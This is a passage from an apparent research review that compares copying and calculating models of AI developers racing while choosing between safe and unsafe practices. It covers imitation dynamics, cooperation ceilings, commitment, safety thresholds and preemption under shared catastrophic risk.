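The calculations for the race so far varied the population size, Z, but kept the race size, N, at two. These two sizes determine whom a developer can copy. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler find that whom players imitate matters more than how they imitate. They analyse nine players divided into three markets of three. If players copy those who did best in their own market, the long-run outcome is the competitive one. If they instead copy players in the other markets, who face the same problem but are not their opponents, each ends up producing 30, the output at which no player gains by being the only one to change.

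If the frontier AI developers all compete for the same prize, N equals Z and they can copy only their opponents. UNSAFE then has an advantage at every stage. Suppose k developers are SAFE and the other Z − k are UNSAFE. Counting only the prize, their payoffs per round are

SAFE: 0

UNSAFE: (1 − p_r) sB / (W(Z − k))

UNSAFE earns more than SAFE in every mixed state whenever the setback risk is below 1. A large population differs because some SAFE developers race only against other SAFE developers and share the prize, which raises the average payoff for SAFE.

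When there are only a few developers, imitation can leave them all much worse off than if they were all SAFE. With five developers and a setback risk of 0.95, each earns 20 if all are SAFE and 1.5 if all are UNSAFE, but imitation keeps them UNSAFE about 83% of the time when β = 0.1 and mutations are rare. At the same level of risk, SAFE spreads unaided when groups of five are drawn from a population of 100.

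A different way of learning could increase cooperation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* shows that in group games where defectors earn more than cooperators, learning rules based on copying others put an upper limit on cooperation. Cooperation can exceed that limit when players instead compare their payoff with what they themselves could earn, or with a standard they have set.

The race results also depend on a questionable assumption about failure. In Han and colleagues' payoffs, a SAFE developer gets none of the prize against an UNSAFE rival, even if the rival has a setback and loses everything. If the survivor collected the prize instead, the SAFE developer in a two-developer race with a setback risk of 0.8 would expect 80 and the UNSAFE one 30, so copying would spread SAFE. If setbacks are independent and an UNSAFE survivor can also take the whole prize, the risk threshold for paired races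 is about 0.6 whether there are two developers or 100. Developers are jointly better off with SAFE once the risk reaches 0.58, so there is almost no dilemma zone at this speed advantage.

In this model, having only a few developers is dangerous because an UNSAFE developer can ruin a careful rival's chances even when its own attempt fails. That could happen if an accident discredited the whole technology or led governments to shut the race down. It is less plausible if the leader's setback is a failed product or a lawsuit.

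### A race that happens once

The percentages above are averages over endless repetition. In the worked example, if all three developers start as UNSAFE, one of them would switch to SAFE and SAFE would then die out 26 times, on average, before it spread to all three. If one revision in a hundred is a mutation, that takes about 2,600 revisions, each based on completed races.

A large population can take far longer to move between equilibria. Among 100 developers who start out UNSAFE, a lone SAFE developer has about a 3 in 10 million billion chance of taking over. The long-run prediction is that the population is almost always SAFE, but reaching that state would take longer than a human lifetime. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* finds that a newcomer's chance of taking over can become exponentially small as the population grows. Antal and colleagues warn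 that, under strong selection, a population may stay in one equilibrium for so long that the average is a poor guide to what an observer would see. Small populations fit the method better in this respect because they move between equilibria much sooner.

Even 26 attempts are too many if the race takes place only once. A race to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy, might end with one developer so far ahead that there is no second race. The outcome would then depend on the strategies developers started with, which the model doesn't explain. The model also keeps the number of developers constant, but a company that loses everything in a setback may not survive to learn from it, which would leave only two developers in a race that began with three.

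One could treat each generation of AI models as a separate race. Developers would then have many chances to observe each other and revise their practices. But the prize for each race would be a temporary lead instead of lasting dominance, and it might be too small compared with ordinary market income for the short-race thresholds to apply.

Another argument for copying in small groups is that it is hard to exploit. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) pits a player who always copies a more successful opponent against one who knows this and plans ahead without limit. In any symmetric game with two players and two choices, the imitator's total payoff never falls behind by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. That loss is trivial over hundreds of rounds, but in a race that happens only once it could be as large as the whole prize.

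### One decision in three

If a developer abandons its safety precautions because of a new chief executive or a quarrel among its founders, the model treats the change as a mutation. One such mutation changes 1% of a population of 100 developers, but a third of a population of three.

With 100 developers, the outcome flips between setback risks of 0.76 and 0.80. With three, and the same settings as in the worked example, there is no such sharp change:

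| Setback risk | Share of time UNSAFE, three developers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 23% |
| 1.00 | 8% |

Even when UNSAFE development is certain to end in the loss of everything, three developers still choose it 8% of the time. At a risk of 0.95, where imitation favours SAFE, if one developer switches to UNSAFE at random, there is a 10% chance that the other two will follow. These figures assume that mutations are rare, but Antal and colleagues expect people to try new strategies fairly often. More frequent mutation would bring the shares of SAFE and UNSAFE closer to equal without changing which is more common. For three particular companies, knowing who runs them and what those people believe would be more useful than knowing which side of a threshold the industry is on.

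### What the finite-population methods can rescue

Researchers developed finite-population methods to account for the effects of small populations, so having few frontier developers is not enough reason to dismiss the models. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), for example, makes no assumption about population size, and the condition at the start of this section is as exact for three players as for 3,000. If three developers follow the imitation rule, the 94% figure is correct for the payoffs given.

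The methods can't show that three developers would follow the rule. In a large population, a learner has almost no influence on the role model's payoff, so that payoff is reasonable evidence of how well a strategy works. Among three developers, the role model's success depends heavily on the learner's own choice. The lone UNSAFE developer earns 30 only while the other two stay SAFE. Once they copy it, all three earn 15. With so few rivals, a developer could easily foresee this. If it compared only its own payoffs, it would see even more easily that with two SAFE rivals it earns 50 by staying SAFE and 30 by switching.

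## Would developers who calculate behave differently from developers who copy?

A developer that copies looks at what its rivals earn, while one that calculates works out what it would earn from each option, given what it expects its rivals to do. The payoffs of the short race are the same whether developers copy or calculate, so they allow a direct comparison.

### Two calculating rivals

Take two developers and count only the prize. If both are SAFE, each earns B/(2W) per round. A developer that switches to UNSAFE wins the whole prize, collects it s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. Mutual SAFE is a Nash equilibrium if such a switch doesn't pay:

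B/(2W) ≥ (1 − p_r) × sB/W, or p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(2s)

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.67. Mutual UNSAFE is also an equilibrium at any risk below 1, because a developer that switches to SAFE alone gets nothing. With the standard settings and a detection probability of 0.5, market income changes this only when the risk reaches about 0.98, where mutual UNSAFE stops being an equilibrium.

| With s = 1.5 | Holds above a setback risk of |
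|---|---|
| Both developers would be better off SAFE | 0.33 |
| Mutual SAFE is a Nash equilibrium | 0.67 |
| Copying favours SAFE among 100 developers | 0.78 |
| Copying favours SAFE between two developers | 1.00 |

Between 0.33 and 0.67, developers who calculate do no better than developers who copy. UNSAFE has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so two perfectly rational developers both choose it, even though each would prefer that both were SAFE. Above 0.67 the race becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each developer wants to be SAFE if the other is, so the problem becomes coordination and trust.

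The payoffs also determine how confident a developer must be that its rival will be SAFE before it does better by being SAFE itself. If it thinks its rival will be SAFE with probability q, it expects q × B/(2W) from SAFE and (1 − p_r) × s × (1 + q) × B/(2W) from UNSAFE. SAFE is better if q is above k/(1 − k), where k = (1 − p_r)s. The required confidence is 82% at a setback risk of 0.70, 43% at 0.80 and 18% at 0.90. It is 50% at 0.78, which is also the threshold for copying in a large population, because risk dominance compares the strategies against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE rivals.

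At a setback risk of 0.7, then, good evidence that the rival is SAFE would persuade a calculating developer to be SAFE too. That evidence wouldn't affect a copier, which responds to the rival's earnings, not its intentions. But a calculator has to estimate the risk, whereas a copier doesn't, because the risk already affects the earnings it compares. A calculator that estimates the risk at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will choose UNSAFE however much it trusts its rival.

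### Cutting a corner once

So far, each developer has had to stay SAFE or UNSAFE for the whole race. In the race Fernández Domingos and Han designed for their online experiment, players choose again every round, which weakens the case for mutual SAFE.

Their race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. A SAFE move is worth one step and an UNSAFE move one and a half. The player who has gone further at the end receives 100, and players who tie get 50 each. Each round also pays a small amount: 1 each if both are SAFE, 2 each if both are UNSAFE, and otherwise 2.4 to the UNSAFE player and 0.6 to the SAFE one. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. Its probability is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was UNSAFE. With p_r as the maximum, the expected totals for players who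 never change their move are:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − p_r) × 121.6 | (1 − p_r) × 68 |

When p_r is above 0.13, both players do better if both play SAFE than if both play UNSAFE. Mutual SAFE is an equilibrium from 0.515 upwards and mutual UNSAFE is one up to 0.921, so there is again a wide range in which both are equilibria. The threshold for mutual SAFE is lower than 0.67 because the payoffs here are totals for one race, and an UNSAFE winner gets nothing extra for finishing early.

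Another possible player is UNSAFE in the first round and then repeats the rival's previous move. Against a rival who is always SAFE, this player is UNSAFE only in the first round and finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is 10%, and the player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 from being SAFE throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing SAFE is not an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks they study (10%, 60% and 90%).

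The original race has the same weakness. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a developer that is UNSAFE for two rounds and SAFE for the rest finishes in 99 rounds instead of 100. It wins the whole prize with a setback risk of at most about 2%. Mutual SAFE is therefore an equilibrium above 0.67 only because the model doesn't include this strategy. The strategy works only if the winner takes everything, however small the lead, and the rival doesn't respond.

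A conditionally SAFE rival responds by copying the UNSAFE move in the second round, while the corner-cutter copies the rival's SAFE move. The two then alternate, so the corner-cutter is UNSAFE in about half the rounds and only ties if the number of rounds is even. With a maximum risk of 90%, its expected payoff is about 57 in a nine-round race, compared with 59 for staying SAFE, and 34 in an eight-round race, compared with 58. With a maximum risk of 60%, opening with UNSAFE still gives a higher payoff on average than staying SAFE.

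In equilibrium, both players are therefore UNSAFE in every round at maximum risks of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to be conditionally SAFE. One reason is an odd feature of the rules, which let the loser keep its earnings from the rounds and face no setback. A player whose rival is always UNSAFE thus does better by staying half a step behind (about 17) than by matching it (7).

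### When the two methods agree

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population of 100 whose members copy one another under strong selection (β = 2). Always UNSAFE is the most common strategy up to a maximum risk of about 0.2, the corner-cutting strategy takes over between 0.2 and 0.6, and conditionally SAFE play dominates above that. This matches the Nash equilibria, since Always UNSAFE and the corner-cutting strategy behave identically when they meet.

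The match is expected in a population of 100. One player's switch hardly affects the others, so earning more than they do is almost the same as earning more than one would have without switching. If a game has a single equilibrium that the population can reach, copying and calculation usually both lead to it. If it has two, as in the short race above 0.67, calculation does not determine which one is reached, while copying favours the risk-dominant one in the long run.

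In a small group, copying and calculating can lead to different choices. Suppose a corner-cutter and a conditionally SAFE player meet in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, and each can copy only the other. The corner-cutter earns 57 and the other earns 13, so the conditionally SAFE player becomes a corner-cutter. Both are then UNSAFE in every round and expect 7 each. A calculating player would not make that switch, and a calculating corner-cutter would see that it could have earned 59.

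As Leininger's work on contests suggested, two copiers behave as if they had calculated correctly but wanted to be ahead instead of well off.

### A ceiling on cooperation

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that copying rules put an upper limit on cooperation in groups of any size. If every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever the group contains both, then under a broad class of copying rules, including the Fermi rule, cooperators make up at most half the group on average over the long run. The theorem assumes that mutation is equally likely in either direction.

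This holds even when cooperating is each player's own best choice. Suppose four players can each put 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by 6 and shared equally among all four. Each contribution returns 1.5 to its contributor, so a player does better by contributing whatever the others do. If all four contribute, each gains 5. If one stops, its gain drops to 4.5, but the other three drop to 3.5. A player who copies whoever is doing best will then stop contributing too.

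The proof compares the real process with an imaginary one in which everybody earns the same:

1. Take any mixed group and change all payoffs to that of the worst-off defector. Cooperators now earn more than before and defectors earn the same or less. Under a copying rule, this can only help cooperation to spread. At every step, then, the real process is no kinder to cooperation than the imaginary one.
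2. In the imaginary process, payoffs no longer distinguish the two actions. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" would change nothing, so over the long run each must account for exactly half.
3. It remains to show that a disadvantage at each step can't turn into an advantage later. Run the imaginary process from two starting groups, one more cooperative than the other, and use the same random draws for both. The group that started out more cooperative never falls behind. The real process therefore stays at or below the imaginary one, and its long-run average can't be above one half.

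*The Cooperation Ceiling* also reports calculations for 28,000 combinations of group size, multiplier and other settings. Under the Fermi rule, average cooperation never exceeded one half. When players compared their payoff with what they themselves would have earned from the other action, average cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the cases where contributing gave a player the higher payoff. The remaining 10% are probably the cases with β = 0, in which payoffs have no influence.

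The theorem applies directly when all the frontier developers compete in one race, because UNSAFE then earns more than SAFE in every mixed group. Copying therefore can't make SAFE the more common choice at any setback risk below 1. But if N developers calculate, all choosing SAFE is an equilibrium when the risk is above 1 − 1/(Ns), which is 0.87 for five developers. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per step, as before, and the risk is 0.95. Each of the five earns 20 if all are SAFE, while one that switched to UNSAFE would win the whole race but expect only 7.5. A calculating developer would therefore stay SAFE if it trusted the other four to do the same.

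The ceiling depends on the payoffs as well as on copying. If a SAFE developer could collect the prize after its UNSAFE rival had a setback, it would sometimes earn more than the rival, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also doesn't apply when 100 developers race in pairs at a risk of 0.8, because SAFE developers earn more than UNSAFE ones as long as most developers are SAFE.

### Harm that falls on everyone

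The Fermi rule depends only on the difference between two payoffs. Anything that adds the same amount to both, or takes it away, cancels out. In the example with the pot, the players all receive the same share, so the multiplier has no effect on who copies whom. It could be 6 or 600. (Under the Moran process, an older biological rule in which players spread in proportion to their payoff, a larger shared benefit does raise cooperation, though never above one half.)

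This has serious consequences when developers share the risk of a catastrophe. In this example, two developers face a setback risk of 0.6, the prize is again worth 100 per step, and each UNSAFE developer also imposes an expected loss of 40 on both of them. The table gives the payoff of the developer on the left, before and after that loss.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
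| SAFE | 50 → 50 | 0 → −40 |
| UNSAFE | 60 → 20 | 30 → −50 |

The catastrophe changes a calculating developer's better choice from UNSAFE to SAFE, whichever the rival chooses. It doesn't change what a copier does, because the payoff gap between a SAFE developer and an UNSAFE one is 60 with or without it. With β = 0.1 and rare mutations, two copiers are both UNSAFE 99.8% of the time in either case, even though the catastrophe lowers their payoff from 30 each to −50 each.

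A copying model therefore can't show developers holding back for fear of a disaster that would hurt them all equally. If they don't hold back in such a model, the copying rule is the reason, so the result isn't evidence about whether real companies would. The loss cancels out exactly only if it is the same for everyone and developers compare themselves only with others who share it. In a large population where a disaster strikes one race at a time, developers in other races escape it, and caution can spread as others copy these higher earners.

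A calculating developer counts only the harm that its own choice adds and that it suffers itself. It may therefore still choose UNSAFE if it believes that a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, or if most of the damage falls on the public.

### Rules between copying and calculating

Companies may compare their own options, which is less demanding than solving a game and less crude than copying. Under introspection dynamics, one player at a time considers an alternative action. It compares its current payoff with what it would have earned from the alternative if everyone else had acted as they did, then switches with a probability given by the Fermi formula. The player doesn't need a role model or a forecast of how rivals will react. As β grows, the rule approaches best response, where the player always chooses the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing now.

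With only two developers, the long-run shares under this rule are easy to calculate. The table uses the short race with the same prize and β = 0.1.

| Setback risk | Two copiers: time UNSAFE | Two introspective developers: time UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 8% |

The introspective pair moves from mostly UNSAFE to mostly SAFE at a risk of 0.78, at any selection strength above zero. Han and colleagues derived the same threshold for copying in a large population, so their formula also holds for two developers if each looks at its own alternatives instead of its rival's earnings. The shared catastrophe also affects the developers' choices under this rule. At a risk of 0.6, the expected loss of 40 per UNSAFE developer reduces the pair's time in UNSAFE from 94% to 6%.

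Introspection suits unequal players better than copying does, because each player considers whether an action would work for itself. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) gives an example with three players who differ in how much they can contribute and how productive their contributions are. Because their incentives differ, they contribute 27%, 50% and 90% of the time in the long run. The formula for these figures works only if a player's gain from switching actions doesn't depend on what others do. An AI race doesn't meet that condition. At a risk of 0.8, switching to UNSAFE loses 20 against a SAFE rival but gains 15 against an UNSAFE one. Players can also differ in how closely they attend to payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) gives each of two introspective players its own sensitivity to payoffs, β, and lets both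 values evolve.

Trying out alternatives can sometimes lead players away from a poor equilibrium. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travelers each claim a value for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other, so repeated undercutting leads to the lowest claim allowed. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) finds that two introspective players can still reach cooperation over a wide range of selection strengths.

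Pereira and Santos, who also worked on the AI race model, apply a similar rule to a whole population in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (2019). In their game, groups of six are drawn from 50 players, and each member can pay 1 into a common fund, which is multiplied by 5.5 and shared among the six. The fund pays out only if at least three contribute. A contribution normally returns 0.92 to the person who makes it, less than the 1 they paid, but the third contribution raises everyone's return from nothing to 2.75.

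When players copied one another, usually few of them contributed. When each player instead asked what it would have earned from the other action, contributors and non-contributors coexisted, and cooperation lasted. A small minority who reasoned this way was enough to make the whole population far more cooperative. When the game required no minimum number of contributors, the new rule made almost no difference, and most players defected under both rules. The AI race divides similarly at a setback risk of 0.67. Below that level, a developer comparing its own options would still choose UNSAFE. Developers face a coordination problem that such reasoning could ease only when the risk is higher.

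Pereira and Santos admit it is a strong assumption that players know what they would have earned with another strategy. A company knows more about its rival's published results than about the profits it would have made from a strategy it never tried. Still, companies make forecasts and budgets to estimate such profits, and they can do so before a race is over.

### A planner against a copier

One frontier developer might plan several moves ahead while another reacts to results. The planner's advantage then depends on which results the other reacts to.

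In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can exploit an opponent who keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff. In the usual version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The exploiter can choose how often to cooperate after each outcome so that its gain above 1 is always three times its opponent's. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which gives it 1.91 per round and the exploiter 3.73.

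This opponent learns without copying. It accepts 1.91 because the alternatives are worse, and ignores that the exploiter earns almost twice as much. A player who copies a more successful rival would start defecting. Duersch and colleagues' finding that a copier can hardly be beaten in games with two choices depends on this switch. If UNSAFE earns more than SAFE when the two meet, a planner can profit from the difference once. The copier then plays UNSAFE too, and no action does better against it. The same limit applies to their model of an arms race, in which two countries choose any level of arms. Copying fails badly in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to another and a planner can keep beating the copier indefinitely.

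Copying protects a firm against one clever rival, but two planners who coordinate can exploit a copier. Duersch and colleagues describe three firms in a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. In one round, the two planners produce 22.5 each and earn about 1,000 apiece, while the copier produces nothing. In the next round, the copier produces 22.5, one planner floods the market, and the other planner produces nothing. The firms that produce lose money, so the idle planner has the best result with a profit of zero. The copier then imitates the idle planner by producing nothing, and the cycle repeats.

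A copier can stay close to a planner and still earn little, and the planner may not want to beat it anyway. Suppose the two race repeatedly, the setback risk is 0.6, and the copier starts out SAFE. If the planner goes UNSAFE, it earns 60 once and then 30 in every later race, because the copier follows. If it stays SAFE, it earns 50 each time. A patient planner therefore stays SAFE, although UNSAFE would earn more in a single race. But it can't lead an UNSAFE copier back to SAFE, because it would earn nothing while it played SAFE alone, and a copier doesn't follow a rival that is doing worse.

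A learner that tries to raise its own payoff is easier to steer, toward good outcomes as well as bad ones. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairs of players who repeatedly chose whether to give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. When both tried only to raise their own payoff, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. The paper then replaced one player with a learner that tried to raise the pair's total when payoffs were about equal, and to close the gap when they weren't. Most pairs then ended up cooperating, because the new player cooperated occasionally and learned to do so in a way that made cooperation profitable for its selfish partner. The method was less reliable in the Stag Hunt, the game that an AI race resembles above 0.67, because one player alone can't always raise the total.

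*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) finds that when firms can switch between copying the most profitable output and choosing a best response, either method can take over. In its model, firms switch based on average past profits, with occasional mistakes. The economist Burkhard Schipper had conjectured that copying would take over if firms could change their method. He had shown that in markets with both kinds of firm, copiers earn more on average, because they keep producing a lot while the best responders cut back to protect the price.

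The earlier market with three firms, no costs and a price of 120 minus total output shows why. Copying has led each firm to produce 40, and for ten rounds they have earned nothing. One firm then calculates its best response, cuts its output to 20 and earns 400. The other two earn 800 each in that round, but their average over eleven rounds is only 73. Calculating therefore appears to have the better record, and the other firms adopt it. All three settle at an output of 30 and a profit of 900 each. The reverse can also happen. If one of the calculating firms starts copying, it still produces 30 and earns the same as the others, which may then take up copying by chance. Ding and colleagues find that one firm changing its method is enough to start either transition.

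## What do models of forward-looking rivals show that copying models leave out?

A player choosing a best response takes the rival's present behaviour as given. A forward-looking player also works out what the rival will do next, including how it will react to the player's own move. Theorists studied arms races and patent races this way long before they applied the method to AI.

### Choosing once, in anticipation

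In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's founding model, published in 2016, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level. The teams choose once, at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

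Suppose each team values only its own safe victory, and everyone knows that one team leads the next by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could choose a level just below 0.3 and win. So the leader drops to 0.2, where the rival can't overtake it even by giving up all safety. The leader is exactly as safe as its lead allows, which means two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

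With more teams, the gap between the best two tends to be smaller, and the winner takes less care. Information matters too. The table gives the risk of disaster under these payoffs if each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

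Teams that know they are weak make up for it by cutting safety, which forces stronger teams to cut some as well. But more information sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If a rival's safe victory is only half as bad as a disaster, and skill ranges from 0 to 1, two teams face a 56% risk when each knows only its own skill and a 42% risk when everyone's skill is public. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects spending on safety. Copying models leave out these effects because copiers ignore information about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

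*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well try to win.

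In the same account, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a similar question numerically and reaches a less hopeful result. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch that stage to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%, but if only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a published scenario, so the comparison illustrates the incentives and doesn't forecast the race.

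### Working backwards

A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival sees it before choosing. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.7, mutual SAFE and mutual UNSAFE are both Nash equilibria when two developers choose at the same time. If one developer instead chooses first, publicly and irreversibly, both choose SAFE. When the first developer chooses SAFE, its rival earns 50 from SAFE and 45 from UNSAFE, so the rival chooses SAFE. When the first developer chooses UNSAFE, its rival earns nothing from SAFE and 22.5 from UNSAFE, so the rival chooses UNSAFE. The first developer can predict both replies, so it chooses SAFE to earn 50 rather than 22.5.

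This outcome is the race's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player has a plan for every situation that could arise, and no player could gain by departing from its plan in any of them. This includes situations that the plans would never lead to, which rules out bluffs.

At a risk of 0.6, for example, the second developer might promise to answer SAFE with SAFE. But once the first developer had committed to SAFE, the second would earn 60 by breaking the promise and 50 by keeping it. The first developer foresees this and chooses UNSAFE, which earns it 30 instead of nothing. Moving first and committing therefore helps only when the rival would have its own reason to follow.

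### Pacing behind a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other continuously. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed between zero and one. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Both firms see each other's capabilities and know all the payoffs.

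In this illustrative example, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Safety rises at half of racing speed, and both firms discount future profits at a steep 50% a year. The firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. They can either race or pace, which means moving exactly as fast as safety does. The table gives the value of each course, in years' worth of starting profits, if the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold.

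| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both pace for ever | Both race for ever | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.22 | 2.33 | Racing only |
| 7% | 2.22 | 2.13 | Pacing and racing |
| 12% | 2.22 | 1.92 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The dividing lines are yearly risks of 5% and 10%. Racing instead of pacing adds 10 percentage points to a firm's yearly profit growth, and a rival's racing takes away 5. If both race, each firm's profits grow 5 points a year faster than if both paced, which is worth the risk only if the yearly risk is below 5%. Below that level, either firm would abandon a joint plan to pace, whatever the other threatened to do. With discounting as steep as in this example, racing for ever is then the only subgame-perfect outcome.

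Above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing to the safety threshold even if its rival is racing and will catch up. It gives up 10 points of growth for a time and avoids a greater risk to its own survival.

Between the two lines, whether the firms pace or race depends on what each expects the other to do. They can sustain pacing with a simple threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so a firm whose rival is racing wants to race too. A firm that broke the arrangement would earn 2.13 instead of 2.22. If the firms instead copied whichever strategy earned more, they would race at any of these risk levels, because a firm that edged ahead would earn more than its rival until a disaster ended both.

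Pacing also has to start in time. If the firms are already above the threshold, they must pause while safety catches up, and they remain in danger as they wait. In the 7% example, both firms would do better to race on if the pause had to last longer than about five months.

### Hidden capabilities

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can then speed up unnoticed, and by the time its rival finds out and retaliates, the firm has a permanent lead.

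With the same numbers, firms can sustain pacing at a yearly risk of 6% only if the lag is under about six months. The limit rises to about 13 months at 7% and about three and a half years at 9%. Above 10%, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag, while below 5% they can't sustain it at all. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at all these risk levels, because a firm that expects its rival to race can't protect itself by slowing down.

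In this model openness makes restraint easier, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it can make teams more reckless. The results differ because the players learn different things. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams see each other's strength before anyone has chosen, and may learn that the contest is close. Here, a firm sees how its rival is behaving and can punish cheating quickly, which helps only if the firm is still able to respond.

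### Waiting for the other to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), complicates this. In its model, each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and stopping is final. Only advancing the frontier risks disaster. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where a further step adds as much to the risk of disaster as to profits. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too. Each firm knows this, so it can stop first and expect its rival to follow.

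If rivals learn of a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. With long enough delays, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they take the technology somewhat too far.

*Racing to Ruin* also drops the assumption that each firm knows its rival is rational. Each firm now thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. In one example, a race would last about a year on average before disaster, and each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational. If firms take more than about 2.3 years to detect a stop, two rational firms can still stop together at the outset. If detection takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If detection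 takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. This result depends on firms holding beliefs about each other's character and choosing when to act on them, so a model in which firms only compare payoffs could not produce it.

### Getting in first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a player will deploy AGI to stop a rival from doing so first. Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D each player's loss if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

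Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines and cancels out, so a player prefers to deploy whenever V is above I/π, which is 12.5 when I = 10 and π = 0.8. But if D is 50, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 25. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 25 the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger D widens this region because it raises the upper limit but doesn't change the value at which players start to deploy.

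Shared harm also cancels out between two copiers, but for a different reason. A copier compares two players in the same outcome, where both suffer the harm, whereas Tan's player compares two outcomes for itself. It finds the same danger in both because it assumes that the rival will deploy if it doesn't. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, the danger would no longer cancel. *Racing to Ruin* allows for this response, and in its model a greater hazard makes the stopping point earlier. Tan's thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment, which leaves out any value in both players waiting.

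The cancellation also ends if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, a belief both players could hold even though at least one would be wrong. Suppose a player rates its own AGI at π = 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Deploying first reduces the danger by a tenth of D, so with D = 50 the player will deploy at any value above 6.25, half the previous threshold. In this case, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race.

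### States that can threaten and bargain

Models of rivalry between states usually have two players who choose between restraint and speed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each either accelerate AGI development or keep to a slower baseline. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but does catastrophic harm to both. The countries have the same information and agree on the harms and benefits. If they choose only once and the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the harm, both accelerate.

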